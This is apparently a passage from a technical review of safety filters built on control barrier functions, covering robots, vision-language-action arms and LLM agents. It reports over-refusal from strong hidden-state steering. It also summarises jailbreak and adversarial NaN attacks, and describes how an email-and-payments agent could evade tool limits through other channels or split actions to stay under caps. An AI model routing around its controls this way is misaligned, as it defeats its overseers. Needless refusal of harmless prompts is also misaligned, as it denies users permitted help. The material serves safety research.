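*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) presents a method that addresses rounding and limits the number of steps. It handles one barrier constraint, g·u ≤ C, with a separate range for each command. The method first sets each command to the end of its range that makes g·u smallest. If the resulting action still breaks the constraint, no action within the ranges satisfies it.

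Otherwise, the algorithm increases a multiplier λ from zero and computes each command as

uᵢ = the proposed value minus λgᵢ/wᵢ, clipped to its range,

where wᵢ is the cost of changing that command. As λ increases, g·u changes along a series of straight lines, with a bend wherever a command reaches or leaves a limit. The algorithm goes from bend to bend until it finds the stretch on which g·u equals C, then solves for λ there exactly. With n commands, there are at most 2n bends, or n if the proposal starts within the ranges.

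In the earlier example, the constraint was 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 and the proposal was (1, 1). If u₁ can range from −1 to 1 but u₂ only from 0.5 to 1, the earlier answer, (0.4, 0.2), is no longer allowed. Clipping it to (0.4, 0.5) would break the constraint, since 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.2. The algorithm instead lowers both commands until u₂ reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.125, then lowers only u₁ until it reaches (0, 0.5), which meets the constraint exactly.

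In a test on 2,560 random problems with up to 32 commands, this algorithm solved all 1,920 that had a solution and correctly rejected the other 640. A standard interior-point solver failed on seven solvable problems, all close to the point where no permitted action remains. This is a bad place for a solver to fail, because the machine needs nearly all its control authority there. With 32 commands, the new algorithm took a median of 0.054 milliseconds, about a tenth of the standard solver's time, and used at most 39 of the 64 possible steps.

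The exact solution still contains rounding errors when a computer calculates it. Autenrieb and colleagues propose a separate check using *interval arithmetic*, which rounds outward at each step to give two numbers that are certain to enclose the true result. The layer accepts an action only if these bounds guarantee that the action satisfies the constraint and the command limits. The check can find that the action is certainly permitted, that no permitted action exists, or that the rounding errors are too large to tell. If they are too large, the layer can check the action that does the most to satisfy the constraint, though it may be far from the proposed action.

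According to the paper, these guarantees cover the numbers stored in the computer but not errors in the model or the measured state. Having a permitted action now does not ensure that one will exist later, or that the machine will stay safe between updates. Limiting the number of steps does not limit the running time on a particular processor. The published tests used ordinary arithmetic, so they do not demonstrate the verified check. The method accepts only one barrier constraint, so a controller with several would first have to merge them.

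### Calculating the answers in advance

An engineer can avoid running a solver in the controller by solving the problem for every possible state beforehand. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) does this for an electric motor whose controller updates every 150 microseconds. The safety filter limits two currents by correcting two voltages.

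They computed a convex control-invariant set for the currents and used h = 1 − γ(x) as the barrier. Here γ(x) is the gauge from the discussion of radial layers, which is 0 at the set's centre and 1 on its boundary. The exact correction is then a linear formula within each of 127 regions. At each update, the processor finds the right region and evaluates its formula. This takes 28.04 microseconds in the worst case, which leaves about 122 microseconds for measuring the currents and driving the motor.

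This guarantee covers the running time on the actual hardware, which a limit on solver steps does not. The guarantee depends on a linear model with only two state variables and a constant motor speed of 1,000 revolutions per minute. The number of regions can grow very quickly with problem size. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues instead solved the quadratic program at every step. This took 3.4 milliseconds on average, more than 20 times the motor's time window.

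A neural network can replace the exact calculation when neither approach is fast enough. In a simulated steering task with six state variables, a network learned to approximate the gauge from a million samples. At each step, the filter used the network to check 128 steering commands. This took 5.47 milliseconds, slightly less than the exact filter's 5.95. The main advantage is that the network takes the same time at every step and has no solver that can fail to converge.

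In exchange, the filter gives up the guarantee that the state never leaves the safe set. If the network's error never exceeds ε, the state converges to an ε-neighbourhood of that set. With an error of 0.02, for example, a state 2% beyond the boundary can be mistaken for one on it. The designer could shrink the coded set to compensate, but would first need a value of ε proven to hold for all relevant states. Wabersich and colleagues suggest limiting how steeply the network's output can change and checking the network on a grid of states. This takes much more computation as variables are added, since a million grid points in six dimensions provide only ten values per variable.

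### When the solver returns no usable number

Some constraint problems can cause the solver to fail. For example, the matrix A in the solver's equations Ax = b might have a row of zeros, or two rows that are multiples of each other. Solving the equations can then involve dividing by zero, which produces NaN ("not a number"). Rounding can also cause failures when A is close to this condition.

*Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can cause this failure when a network computes A from its input. In one task, a network read a traffic sign and passed constraints to a layer that chose a car's speed and acceleration. The researchers searched for changes to the image that would turn a row or column of A into zeros. The attack produced undefined output in every speed-planning test and in at least 98% of tests on two other tasks.

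Their defence limits the *condition number* of A, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and one of them is zero when the equations break down. The defence raises any singular value below σ_max/B to σ_max/B, where σ_max is the largest, which keeps the condition number at or below B. None of the attacks produced NaN with B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200.

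The defence ensures a defined answer by changing the constraint. If A is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.001, and b = (1, 0.001), the correct answer is (1, 1). With B = 100, the second entry of A becomes 0.01 and the answer becomes (1, 0.1). Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error is at most the original condition number divided by B, which is 1,000% in this example. For a singular matrix, the bound is infinite. A safety layer therefore has to check the new answer against the original constraint.

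A checking program also has to check answers that look normal. Wong and colleagues found that qpth, a software library for OptNet layers, returned a wrong answer without a warning when no solution existed. The program can also miss NaN, because any comparison such as "NaN is greater than 0.001" is false. If it rejects actions whose violation exceeds 0.001, NaN will get through. Accepting only actions whose violation is at most 0.001 prevents this.

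### What a timeout should trigger

If the solver doesn't return a verified answer in time, the controller must still output an action. Using the network's proposed action would remove the protection just when the correction is hardest to compute. Repeating the last action is safe only if the filter has reserved enough margin for another interval, as the spacecraft filter does. Outputting zero isn't always safe either, since a quadrotor with zero thrust falls. Wong and colleagues argue against a single default action for a car, because the safest action on a highway depends on the surrounding traffic.

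A better fallback is the next action from the last verified plan, or the action of a backup policy that the filter has already shown to be safe from the current state. The controller should have this action ready before it starts the solver, and replace it only if a new answer arrives in time and passes the checks. Checking an answer takes much less computation than solving for one. For the quadrotor layer in PS2-RL, with 110 inequalities and four commands, the check takes at most 440 multiplications. *ROTEC* (2022) includes a similar rule for accepting or rejecting answers in a system that adjusts the driver's steering to prevent rollover.

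The safety margin also has to cover the time spent waiting for the solver. A vehicle that needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s under full braking needs 25.5 metres if it may coast for 50 milliseconds before a timeout triggers the brakes, and 26 metres if it may be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time.

Repeated timeouts are more dangerous than a single one. With an exact model, the controller could follow its stored plan to the end and then switch to the terminal controller. In practice, each step of an old plan does not use the latest measurements, so wind and other disturbances push the machine further from the predicted path. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh warn that frequent use of the stored plan weakens feedback, so they try to make the solver converge in time instead of relying on the fallback.

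## When the model of the robot or its surroundings is wrong

Even with an exact and instant solver, a barrier layer's safety proof assumes that the coded dynamics match the machine, disturbances stay within a stated bound, the measured state is correct, and the coded safe set contains no harmful states. A steep road or a dirty camera lens can make these assumptions false, and retraining the policy does not affect whether they hold.

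If the road slopes down toward the wall by about 5%, gravity adds 0.5 m/s² of acceleration that the model leaves out. Full braking then slows the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², as on the wet road in the earlier example, so it needs v²/3 metres to stop. At 5 metres from the wall and 4 m/s, the coded barrier h = d − v²/4 equals 1, which counts as safe, but the vehicle hits the wall at 1 m/s even if it brakes fully at once.

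The error can also cause a collision when the vehicle still has room to stop. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, immediate full braking would leave 0.67 metres to spare. But with γ = 1, the layer requires braking of only 1 m/s², and the slope cancels half of that. If the network keeps proposing acceleration, the layer brakes harder as the margin shrinks but reaches full braking only after about 1.2 seconds, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

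### Margins for disturbances

A *robust* barrier requires the condition to hold for the worst disturbance that the designer allows. If the dynamics are ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u + w and the length of w never exceeds W, the worst w points in the direction in which h falls fastest. The condition becomes

∇h·(a + Bu) − W‖∇h‖ ≥ −γh.

*Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) applies the same worst-case principle to errors that depend on the action.

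Adding the extra term to an existing barrier may require more braking than the actuators can provide. On the boundary of the old safe set, the sloping road would require braking of 2.5 m/s². The designer therefore also has to shrink the set, using h = d − v²/3, which changes the limit to u ≤ 3γh/(2v) − 2. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, the new limit requires braking of 1.75 m/s², compared with 1 m/s² before. The extra braking is unnecessary on a level road.

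A designer who adds no margin may still get a weaker guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that an ordinary barrier can keep a disturbed system in a relaxed version of its safe set. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses *input-to-state safety*, a property in which the protected set grows with the disturbance and equals the original set when there is none. On the slope, at speeds up to 4 m/s, the barrier falls at most 1 m/s faster than the layer intends. By the earlier calculation for solver errors, it would stay above −1/γ if the vehicle's brakes could meet the condition outside the original set, but they are too weak.

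Measuring the disturbance during operation can make the controller less cautious. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) recommends learning uncertain model parameters from incoming data, because assuming a fixed worst case makes the controller act more conservatively. But the estimate takes time to settle. In one simulation in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), the system left its safe set while the initial estimation error was still large, because it had started outside the smaller set that the theorem requires.

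### Margins for errors in the measured state

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, deal with a controller that sees only an estimate x̂ of the state, perhaps from a camera. Write the rate of change of h as p(x) + q(x)·u. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, the layer can require

p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u + γh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_p + L_h + L_q‖u‖),

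where L_p, L_h and L_q bound how steeply p, γh and q change with the state. The right side is the most that the left side could drop between the estimated state and the true one, so the ordinary condition holds at the true state. The term in ‖u‖ turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex.

The table applies these margins to the vehicle at 6 metres and 4 m/s, with γ = 1. The state error combines the errors in distance and speed.

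| What the designer allows for | Required braking |
|---|---|
| no errors | 1 m/s² |
| a push of up to 0.5 m/s² toward the wall | 1.75 m/s² |
| a state error of up to 0.1 | about 1.2 m/s² |
| a state error of up to 0.5 | more than the brakes can deliver |

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that estimated its position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. With an assumed error bound of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in its safe set, while an ordinary filter let it leave. This result supports the method, but the theorem does not strictly cover the run. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound, and they estimated the steepness constants from a grid of sample points, which can miss the steepest place.

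The hard part is finding a valid ε for a learned model. Dean and colleagues use a bound of the form

error ≤ Lr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of the current state, σ reflects the noise in the labels, and L limits how fast the true relation can change. With L = 1, r = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, a hundred nearby examples give a bound of 0.1 and twenty-five give 0.15. An engineer can therefore collect more data where the barrier tolerates less error. But such a bound holds only with high probability and for certain learning methods, and Dean and colleagues note that machine learning research usually studies the average error, whereas safety requires a bound at every point. The Gaussian-process layer of Cheng and colleagues similarly depends on an error estimate that holds in every state the system visits.

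Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, remove the error bound from the controller. They require ḣ + γh to be at least k₁y + k₂y², where y = ‖q‖ measures how strongly the action affects h. A wrong state estimate makes the controller choose a slightly wrong action. If that action is never off by more than k₁, the original safe set stays protected. If it is off by a larger amount e, the protected set grows to

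h ≥ −(e − k₁)²/(4k₂γ),

provided that the measurement error stays below a second, larger threshold. The engineer needs the error bound only to work out which set the finished controller protects.

This method also reduces performance. In a simulation, a robot had to follow a winding path inside a corridor while an adversarial error made it appear safer than it was. An ordinary barrier failed at an error of 0.1. With k₁ = k₂ = 2, the robot stayed safe at that error but kept near the centre of the corridor and stopped following the path. Raising the constants further can make the controller so sensitive that small measurement errors become large action errors. If a barrier function exists, the stronger condition always has a solution when actions are unlimited. With limited braking, it may have no solution on the boundary of the vehicle's safe set, where the brakes are already needed at full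 force.

### Constraints learned from images

For some hazards, no engineer can write down h at all. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, using only camera images and the position of its gripper. Their method, LatentCBF, learns the barrier in four stages:

1. A world model learns to compress images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and to predict how z changes after an action.
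2. People label recorded images as spilled or not spilled, and a network ℓ(z) learns to be positive for safe images and negative for failures.
3. A critic Q(z, u) learns the worst margin ahead, from the same equation as the critic in ShieldVLA. A fallback policy learns to choose the action with the highest Q.
4. At run time, the filter samples thousands of actions and picks one close to the proposal that satisfies Q(z, u) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, u_safe) − ε), where u_safe is the fallback action, α is below 1, and ε is a small allowance for learning errors.

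Two changes to training made this work. A network trained only to separate safe images from failures jumps from one value to another at the boundary, so Q gives little warning as a spill approaches. Penalizing steep slopes in ℓ makes it change gradually, without extra labels. The critic also needs examples of the actions it will later evaluate, so half of its training runs come from a task policy instead of the cautious fallback.

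In 60 trials per method on the real arm, the unfiltered policy spilled the bag in 62% of trials and succeeded in the rest. A filter that switched to the fallback policy whenever Q fell too low prevented every spill but left the arm stalled in 62% of trials. LatentCBF also had no spills and succeeded in 80% of trials.

By the barrier argument, a system that meets the condition still stays where Q is positive. But the argument no longer proves that this region contains no spills, or that a permitted action always exists there, because both now depend on trained networks. Restoring the proof would require bounding the networks' errors over every latent state the robot can reach, and such states often have 512 or more components. The allowance ε is a tuning choice and does not bound these errors. The remaining evidence is the test record, and 60 trials without a spill are compatible, at 95% confidence,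 with a spill rate of nearly 5%. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the learned parts rule out a formal guarantee.

### Layers for vision-language-action robots

AEGIS, the safety layer in *VLSA* (December 2025), enforces an explicit geometric barrier and uses learned models only to find the hazard. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle from the instruction and the scene. A detector locates that object in the image, depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points, and the software fits an ellipsoid around them. A quadratic program then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the robot's hand, taking 0.356 milliseconds per correction.

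The paper's theorem guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent. The software can break the second condition because it discards the farthest 20% of points to remove stray measurements, and some of those points may belong to the obstacle.

Three systems extend the idea. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, drop the separate model that names obstacles. They found that one *attention head*, a component that weighs parts of the input, reliably indicates which object the robot is reaching for. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle and tracks it at every step. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and tracks the hazard using points in the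 camera image. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, build a three-dimensional map of occupied space and solve Poisson's equation on it. The solution is a smooth function, zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space, which they use as the barrier for sample points over the whole arm and any object it holds.

All four used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on versions of SafeLIBERO, a benchmark introduced with AEGIS. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision and the share in which the robot completed its task, without and then with the layer. The results can't be used to rank the layers because the definitions of a collision differ.

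| Source | Obstacles | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal | still and moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own rules. With AEGIS, the robot collided in 27.0% of episodes but completed 68.1% of tasks, so the two layers had similar rates of success without a collision, 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the full-body filter. Without protection for the held object, the full-body filter's collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

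On a real arm, Agarwal's filter reduced the episodes in which the robot touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3, but completed placements also fell, from 13 to 11. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their filter on an arm that placed a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

Training can also remove many collisions. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks and trained eight vision-language-action models to imitate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, without a safety layer. When the best of them, again π0.5, had to reach around unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, it collided in 10.0% of runs and succeeded in 51.3%, so it failed far more often by not finishing than by hitting something. A planner with access to the exact scene had no collisions and succeeded in 87.0%. Using 500 demonstrations per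 task instead of 50 lowered the collision rate by only 2.7 percentage points. In a tabletop task, rearranging the objects raised collisions from 2.7% to 6.3%. A geometric layer should handle this sort of change well if it detects the objects correctly.

### Failures of the layer and failures to see the hazard

*VLSA* attributes its remaining collisions mainly to perception errors: AEGIS named the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or made it too small. It also mentions the parts of the arm that the safety layer does not guard. Later experiments suggest that perception accounts for a smaller share of the collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle labels, and it still collided in more than a quarter of episodes. Park and colleagues built a similar filter that located a stationary obstacle from the simulator's data, and it collided in about 21% of episodes.

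Agarwal replaced the perception system piece by piece, in tests where the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped.

| Information about the hazard | Collisions |
|---|---|
| no layer | 46.0% |
| detected shape, tracked motion | 22.4% |
| detected shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| exact shape, true motion | 18.4% |

Perfect perception would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the collisions that remained with the layer. Weaknesses in the layer could explain the rest. Its program leaves out the hazard's speed, approximates how the arm's links move, and does not guard the elbow or upper arm. When the program has no solution, the robot carries out the policy's original action. In a separate test with stationary hazards and exact shapes, guarding the wrist and forearm reduced collisions from 21.9% to 14.4%, so leaving those links unguarded accounted for about a third of the collisions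 in that test.

Such averages can hide errors in naming. Agarwal's collision rate was 22.4% both when the vision-language model named the hazard and when the correct name was supplied. But in six of 624 episodes the model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded a different object. The program could then satisfy every constraint while the real hazard had no protection.

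Some hazards come from the instruction. Cui and colleagues gave two language models for robots a scene and a dangerous request. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of subtle traps, while RynnBrain refused 56% of the malicious instructions and 36% of the traps. A barrier built from distances cannot prevent harm that the robot causes without a collision.

### Testing the assumptions separately

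Defenders of constraint layers can reply that a conditional guarantee is still useful, because engineers can test its conditions without testing the policy. A technician can measure the vehicle's braking on wet and sloping roads before anyone trains a network, and the result stays valid after retraining. With the method of Nanayakkara and colleagues, an engineer can measure the sensor error afterwards and calculate which set the controller protects. When something goes wrong, tests like Agarwal's can show which assumption failed. Engineers can't check a policy trained with penalties one assumption at a time, because its safety depends on all its weights together.

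This argument works well for brakes, motors and sensors with a known error range. It is weaker when the policy influences whether an assumption holds. Camera errors, for example, depend on where the robot goes, and both *VLSA* and Nakamura and colleagues found that a filter can push the robot into situations that its policy never met in training. The policy also determines how much a false assumption matters. On the sloping road, a network that always brakes early never reaches the states that the layer wrongly certifies as safe, but one trained to use the whole permitted set goes straight to them. Engineers therefore have to repeat some tests with the policy and layer running together.

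The weakest assumption in the argument is that the software has found every hazard and enclosed it completely. A braking test covers a few variables with known ranges, but nobody can list all the objects, lighting conditions and instructions that a household robot will encounter. A perception test covers only the scenes in its sample, so the evidence for this assumption is statistical, like the evidence for a policy trained with penalties.

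## Why these layers do not extend to open-ended general agents

A robot arm acts only through its joints. An agent built on a language model can write messages, run programs and operate other software, and it lacks most of what a constraint layer needs. Suppose that a company lets such an agent handle its email and pay its bills from an account holding $40,000. To constrain the agent as the earlier layers constrain a vehicle, an engineer would need:

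- actions with a meaningful distance between them;
- a state that records everything relevant to harm;
- a model of consequences;
- a safe set that someone can write down;
- a fallback that is always safe;
- control of every channel through which the agent acts.

### Testing the premises on email and payments

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions to find the nearest permitted one. Payment amounts have such a measure. If the limit is $500 and the agent proposes $800, the nearest permitted payment is $500, though paying part of a bill may cause more trouble than paying nothing. Account numbers have no useful distance, because changing one digit sends the money to a stranger. Text has the same problem, because removing "not" from "do not release the payment" reverses its meaning. A layer can reject an unsafe action or replace it with a fixed one without measuring distance,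 but it then loses the small corrections that preserve most of a policy's performance.

The missing state is a more serious problem. Suppose an email gives new bank details for a supplier. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the same words. A filter that sees only the text must treat both cases alike, so it either blocks a genuine payment or permits a fraudulent one. Calling the supplier to check the details would help more than improving the filter. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply control theory to language-model agents and note a strict solution: call a situation safe only if every true state consistent with the agent's information is safe. Under that rule, the agent could not pay anyone whose message might be forged.

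The agent also needs to predict what its actions will do. A payment lowers the balance by a known amount, but the effect of an email depends on who reads it and what they do next. If a model predicts the outcome correctly for 99.9% of emails and the agent sends 200 a day, the model is wrong about once every five days, and the error may involve the most important email. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. Errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions.

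Some safe sets are easy to write down, such as "keep at least $20,000 in the account," which is a single inequality. But "do not mislead customers" would require a function that is positive for every honest message and negative for every misleading one. Checking facts would not be enough, because true statements and genuine photographs can mislead when presented out of context, as Andrew Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

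The obvious fallback is to do nothing. This often works in an office, where a bill can wait until a person has looked at it, but it causes harm if wages are due at noon. Earlier actions can also remove the safe options. Suppose the agent orders equipment for $25,000, payable in 30 days. The balance rule permits the order because it leaves the balance at $40,000. When the bill arrives, paying it would break the rule by taking the balance down to $15,000, and not paying it would break the contract. The rule therefore lacks recursive feasibility. A designer could subtract unpaid orders from the balance, much as the vehicle's barrier subtracts its stopping distance. But the agent can also commit the company by promising something in an email, which no ledger records.

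A vehicle's safety layer sits between the network and the motors, so every command passes through it. A general agent with a payment tool could also move money by asking the accountant to make a transfer or by running a program that contacts the bank, and a limit on the tool would cover neither route. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls the missing condition *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the interface that the proof covers.

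### Barrier functions inside a language model

Researchers have tried to recover some of these premises by constraining the model's internal numbers instead of its text. A language model generates one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each layer, it computes a *hidden state* z, a long list of numbers that depends on the text so far. Software can measure the distance between hidden states and change them directly.

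Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use this for a method called BarrierSteer. It has three stages:

1. The researchers collect safe and unsafe replies and record the hidden state at every token. Every token of an unsafe reply gets the label "unsafe", even if only one sentence is harmful.
2. They train small networks b(z) to be positive for safe hidden states. For an unsafe one, at least one of the networks should be negative.
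3. While the model writes, the software treats the latest change in the hidden state as a proposed action and corrects it if necessary.

With a single barrier, the correction solves

minimize ‖u − (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇b(zₜ)·u + αb(zₜ) ≥ 0,

and then sets the hidden state to zₜ₋₁ + u. This is the barrier condition from robotics, with α in place of γ, so the projection formula for one linear constraint solves it. To enforce several barriers, the method merges them with the same formula that Chen, Mestres and colleagues used for several obstacles.

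The researchers tested four models with prompts designed to extract harmful replies. They used the same nine kinds of attack in training and testing, but tested on harmful requests that were not in the training data. They also tested an *adaptive* attack, left out of training, that optimizes its prompts against the protected model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first without the barrier and then with it.

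| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with at least 140 for an earlier method that searches for a safe hidden state by gradient descent. In a test on Qwen2-1.5B with 14 categories of harm, a barrier for one category reduced harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 barriers together reduced them to 0.9%.

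General knowledge scores hardly changed in the main test, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Stronger steering did more damage. With α = 1 instead of 0.01, none of the nine known attacks succeeded against Qwen2-1.5B, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts in a test of overcaution, up from 28% without the barrier.

The BarrierSteer theorem covers only the scores b(z), one step at a time. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text. Even a perfect judge of text could not protect the company from the forged email, because the model's hidden state after reading the email is the same whoever wrote it.

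An ordinary barrier also lets its score come arbitrarily close to the limit. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues, in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, proposed a filter that keeps a reserve. Let h be the distance of a toxicity score below its limit, and let ε be the smallest acceptable distance. The filter uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, such as

V = log(h/(h − ε)),

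which grows without bound as h falls toward ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The filter makes V fall toward its value at a chosen target distance whenever h is below that target. In an idealized continuous model of text generation, Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and the target. The starting state must also not be approaching the limit too fast, and the correction can be as large as necessary.

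Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy network with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and a score that measures how far the last token points from a fixed "safe" direction. The limits on h were ε = 0.1 and a target of 0.3. Across 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with an ordinary barrier. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of its runs, h still fell below 0.1, possibly because the software updates in separate steps while the proof assumes continuous correction. They say their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and the score, not to deployed language models.

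### Guardrails trained on outcomes

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world rather than by how the text looks. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the safety margin is $50 minus the cart total. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns to estimate the smallest future margin, like the critic in ShieldVLA. ReGuard's estimate assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, ReGuard replaces the action with one from its own fallback policy, so it doesn't need a way to measure the distance between actions. A small language model with about a billion weights supplies both the estimate and the fallback.

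In one experiment, the guardrail read a written description of a car's surroundings and chose at each step whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table compares several policies that controlled the car the whole time.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| trained with the exact physical state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| trained on a language model's judgment of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
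| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, but ReGuard still overestimated its fallback, identifying only 56% of the proposed actions from which the fallback would fail. Pairing a strong recovery policy with a monitor that predicts only whether the next step causes a crash did little to improve the success rate because, as with a one-step safety layer, the alarm came too late for the car to recover.

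In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was built on. GPT-4o also stayed within budget for seven without special training, so a more capable agent may need less help with a familiar task.

An agent that sends email is harder to constrain because it influences the world through other people. Pandya and colleagues studied this with a guardrail that could only advise a simulated driver. Even though the researchers told the guardrail which way to steer, the failure rate fell only from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who ignored advice that did not seem urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

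ReGuard's estimate is closer to the actual harm than a score for toxic text is, but the guardrail still acts on a trained network's prediction, with no proof that the margin will stay positive. Training also requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent. The company could simulate its bank balance in a few lines of code, but simulating its customers, suppliers and fraudsters would be much harder.

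### Exact limits on narrow interfaces

A daily spending cap satisfies all the premises for the money it covers. Let S be the amount already spent today. The payment software permits a payment p only if S + p ≤ 1,000, and then adds p to S. The state is one number, the model is addition, and paying nothing always keeps S within the cap, so the cap is a hard constraint.

The software still has to be correct. If the agent requests two $600 payments at the same time, the software might check both against S = 0 and approve them, for a total of $1,200. It therefore has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next.

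Moon and Varshney prove limits of this kind for PocketFlow, a small program that connects a language model to tools. They assume the model may propose any action. PocketFlow accepts four types of action and checks each one. It can read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny, a language whose software checks proofs about programs, verified that no sequence of actions can break these rules. Each execution path took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check.

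A broader interface weakens the guarantee. If the approved list includes a general command line, the agent can use it to run almost anything, so the rule about approved tools offers little protection even when the agent follows it. The proof also does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, because the rules refer to actions and their arguments, not to what a message means to its reader.

A correct proof can also verify a useless rule. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications. In one version, a rule covered a record that the formal model never filled in. The rule was true because it had nothing to apply to, and it passed the proof checker and three quality tests.

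*Grammar-constrained output* applies similar limits while the model is writing. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break a required format and rescales the remaining probabilities, like the distributional mask described earlier. It must also block tokens that leave no valid continuation. For example, a payment command could require one of 40 approved suppliers followed by an amount of at most three digits, so the model cannot name another recipient or request $1,000. The format guarantees a well-formed payment to an approved supplier, but the invoice may still be false.

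A language model can also supervise a machine that has its own constraint layer. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends letting the model choose goals every few seconds or minutes while a faster, certified controller keeps the system stable. In a building, for example, the model could choose a target temperature between 18 and 24 °C and leave the heating commands to the controller. If the controller's action changes by at most L times any change in its settings, an error of size δ in the model's choice changes the action by at most Lδ. This bound applies because the settings are numbers and the distance between them is meaningful.

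Du and Chan present this as a design template rather than a theorem, because it requires a bound on the language model's errors. In some designs the model also sets the constraints, so the controller can correctly enforce a bad limit. They find that more capable models often have weaker formal assurance, and they call the shortage of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

### How permitted steps can add up to harm

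An agent can obey a limit on each action and still cause the harm that the limit was meant to prevent. If payments are capped at $500 each with no daily cap, for example, the agent can send $9,800 in 20 payments of $490.

Harm may depend on a combination of actions. Suppose that actions A and B are each harmless alone but dangerous together. A rule applied to each action separately can forbid A, forbid B, or allow both. To allow either one but not both, the rule needs a record of what the agent has already done. A designer who knows about the combination can add that record to the state, as with the daily total for payments.

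When a constraint limits what information an agent may disclose, the designer may not know which combinations of facts are dangerous. The agent might tell one caller which supplier the company uses, another when it pays its bills, and a third what its invoices look like. Each answer could be acceptable on its own, but together they would help someone forge an invoice. With 30 such facts there are about a billion possible combinations, and which ones are dangerous depends on what the callers already know and whether they talk to one another.

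Steps that seem to improve safety can also use up the means of recovery. In the shopping experiment, one unprotected model removed small items from an expensive cart. Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, but after five, the large items were still there and the model could do nothing more. ReGuard chose items whose removal brought the final total under $50. It could learn to do this because the simulator tracked a single total and reported the result at checkout.

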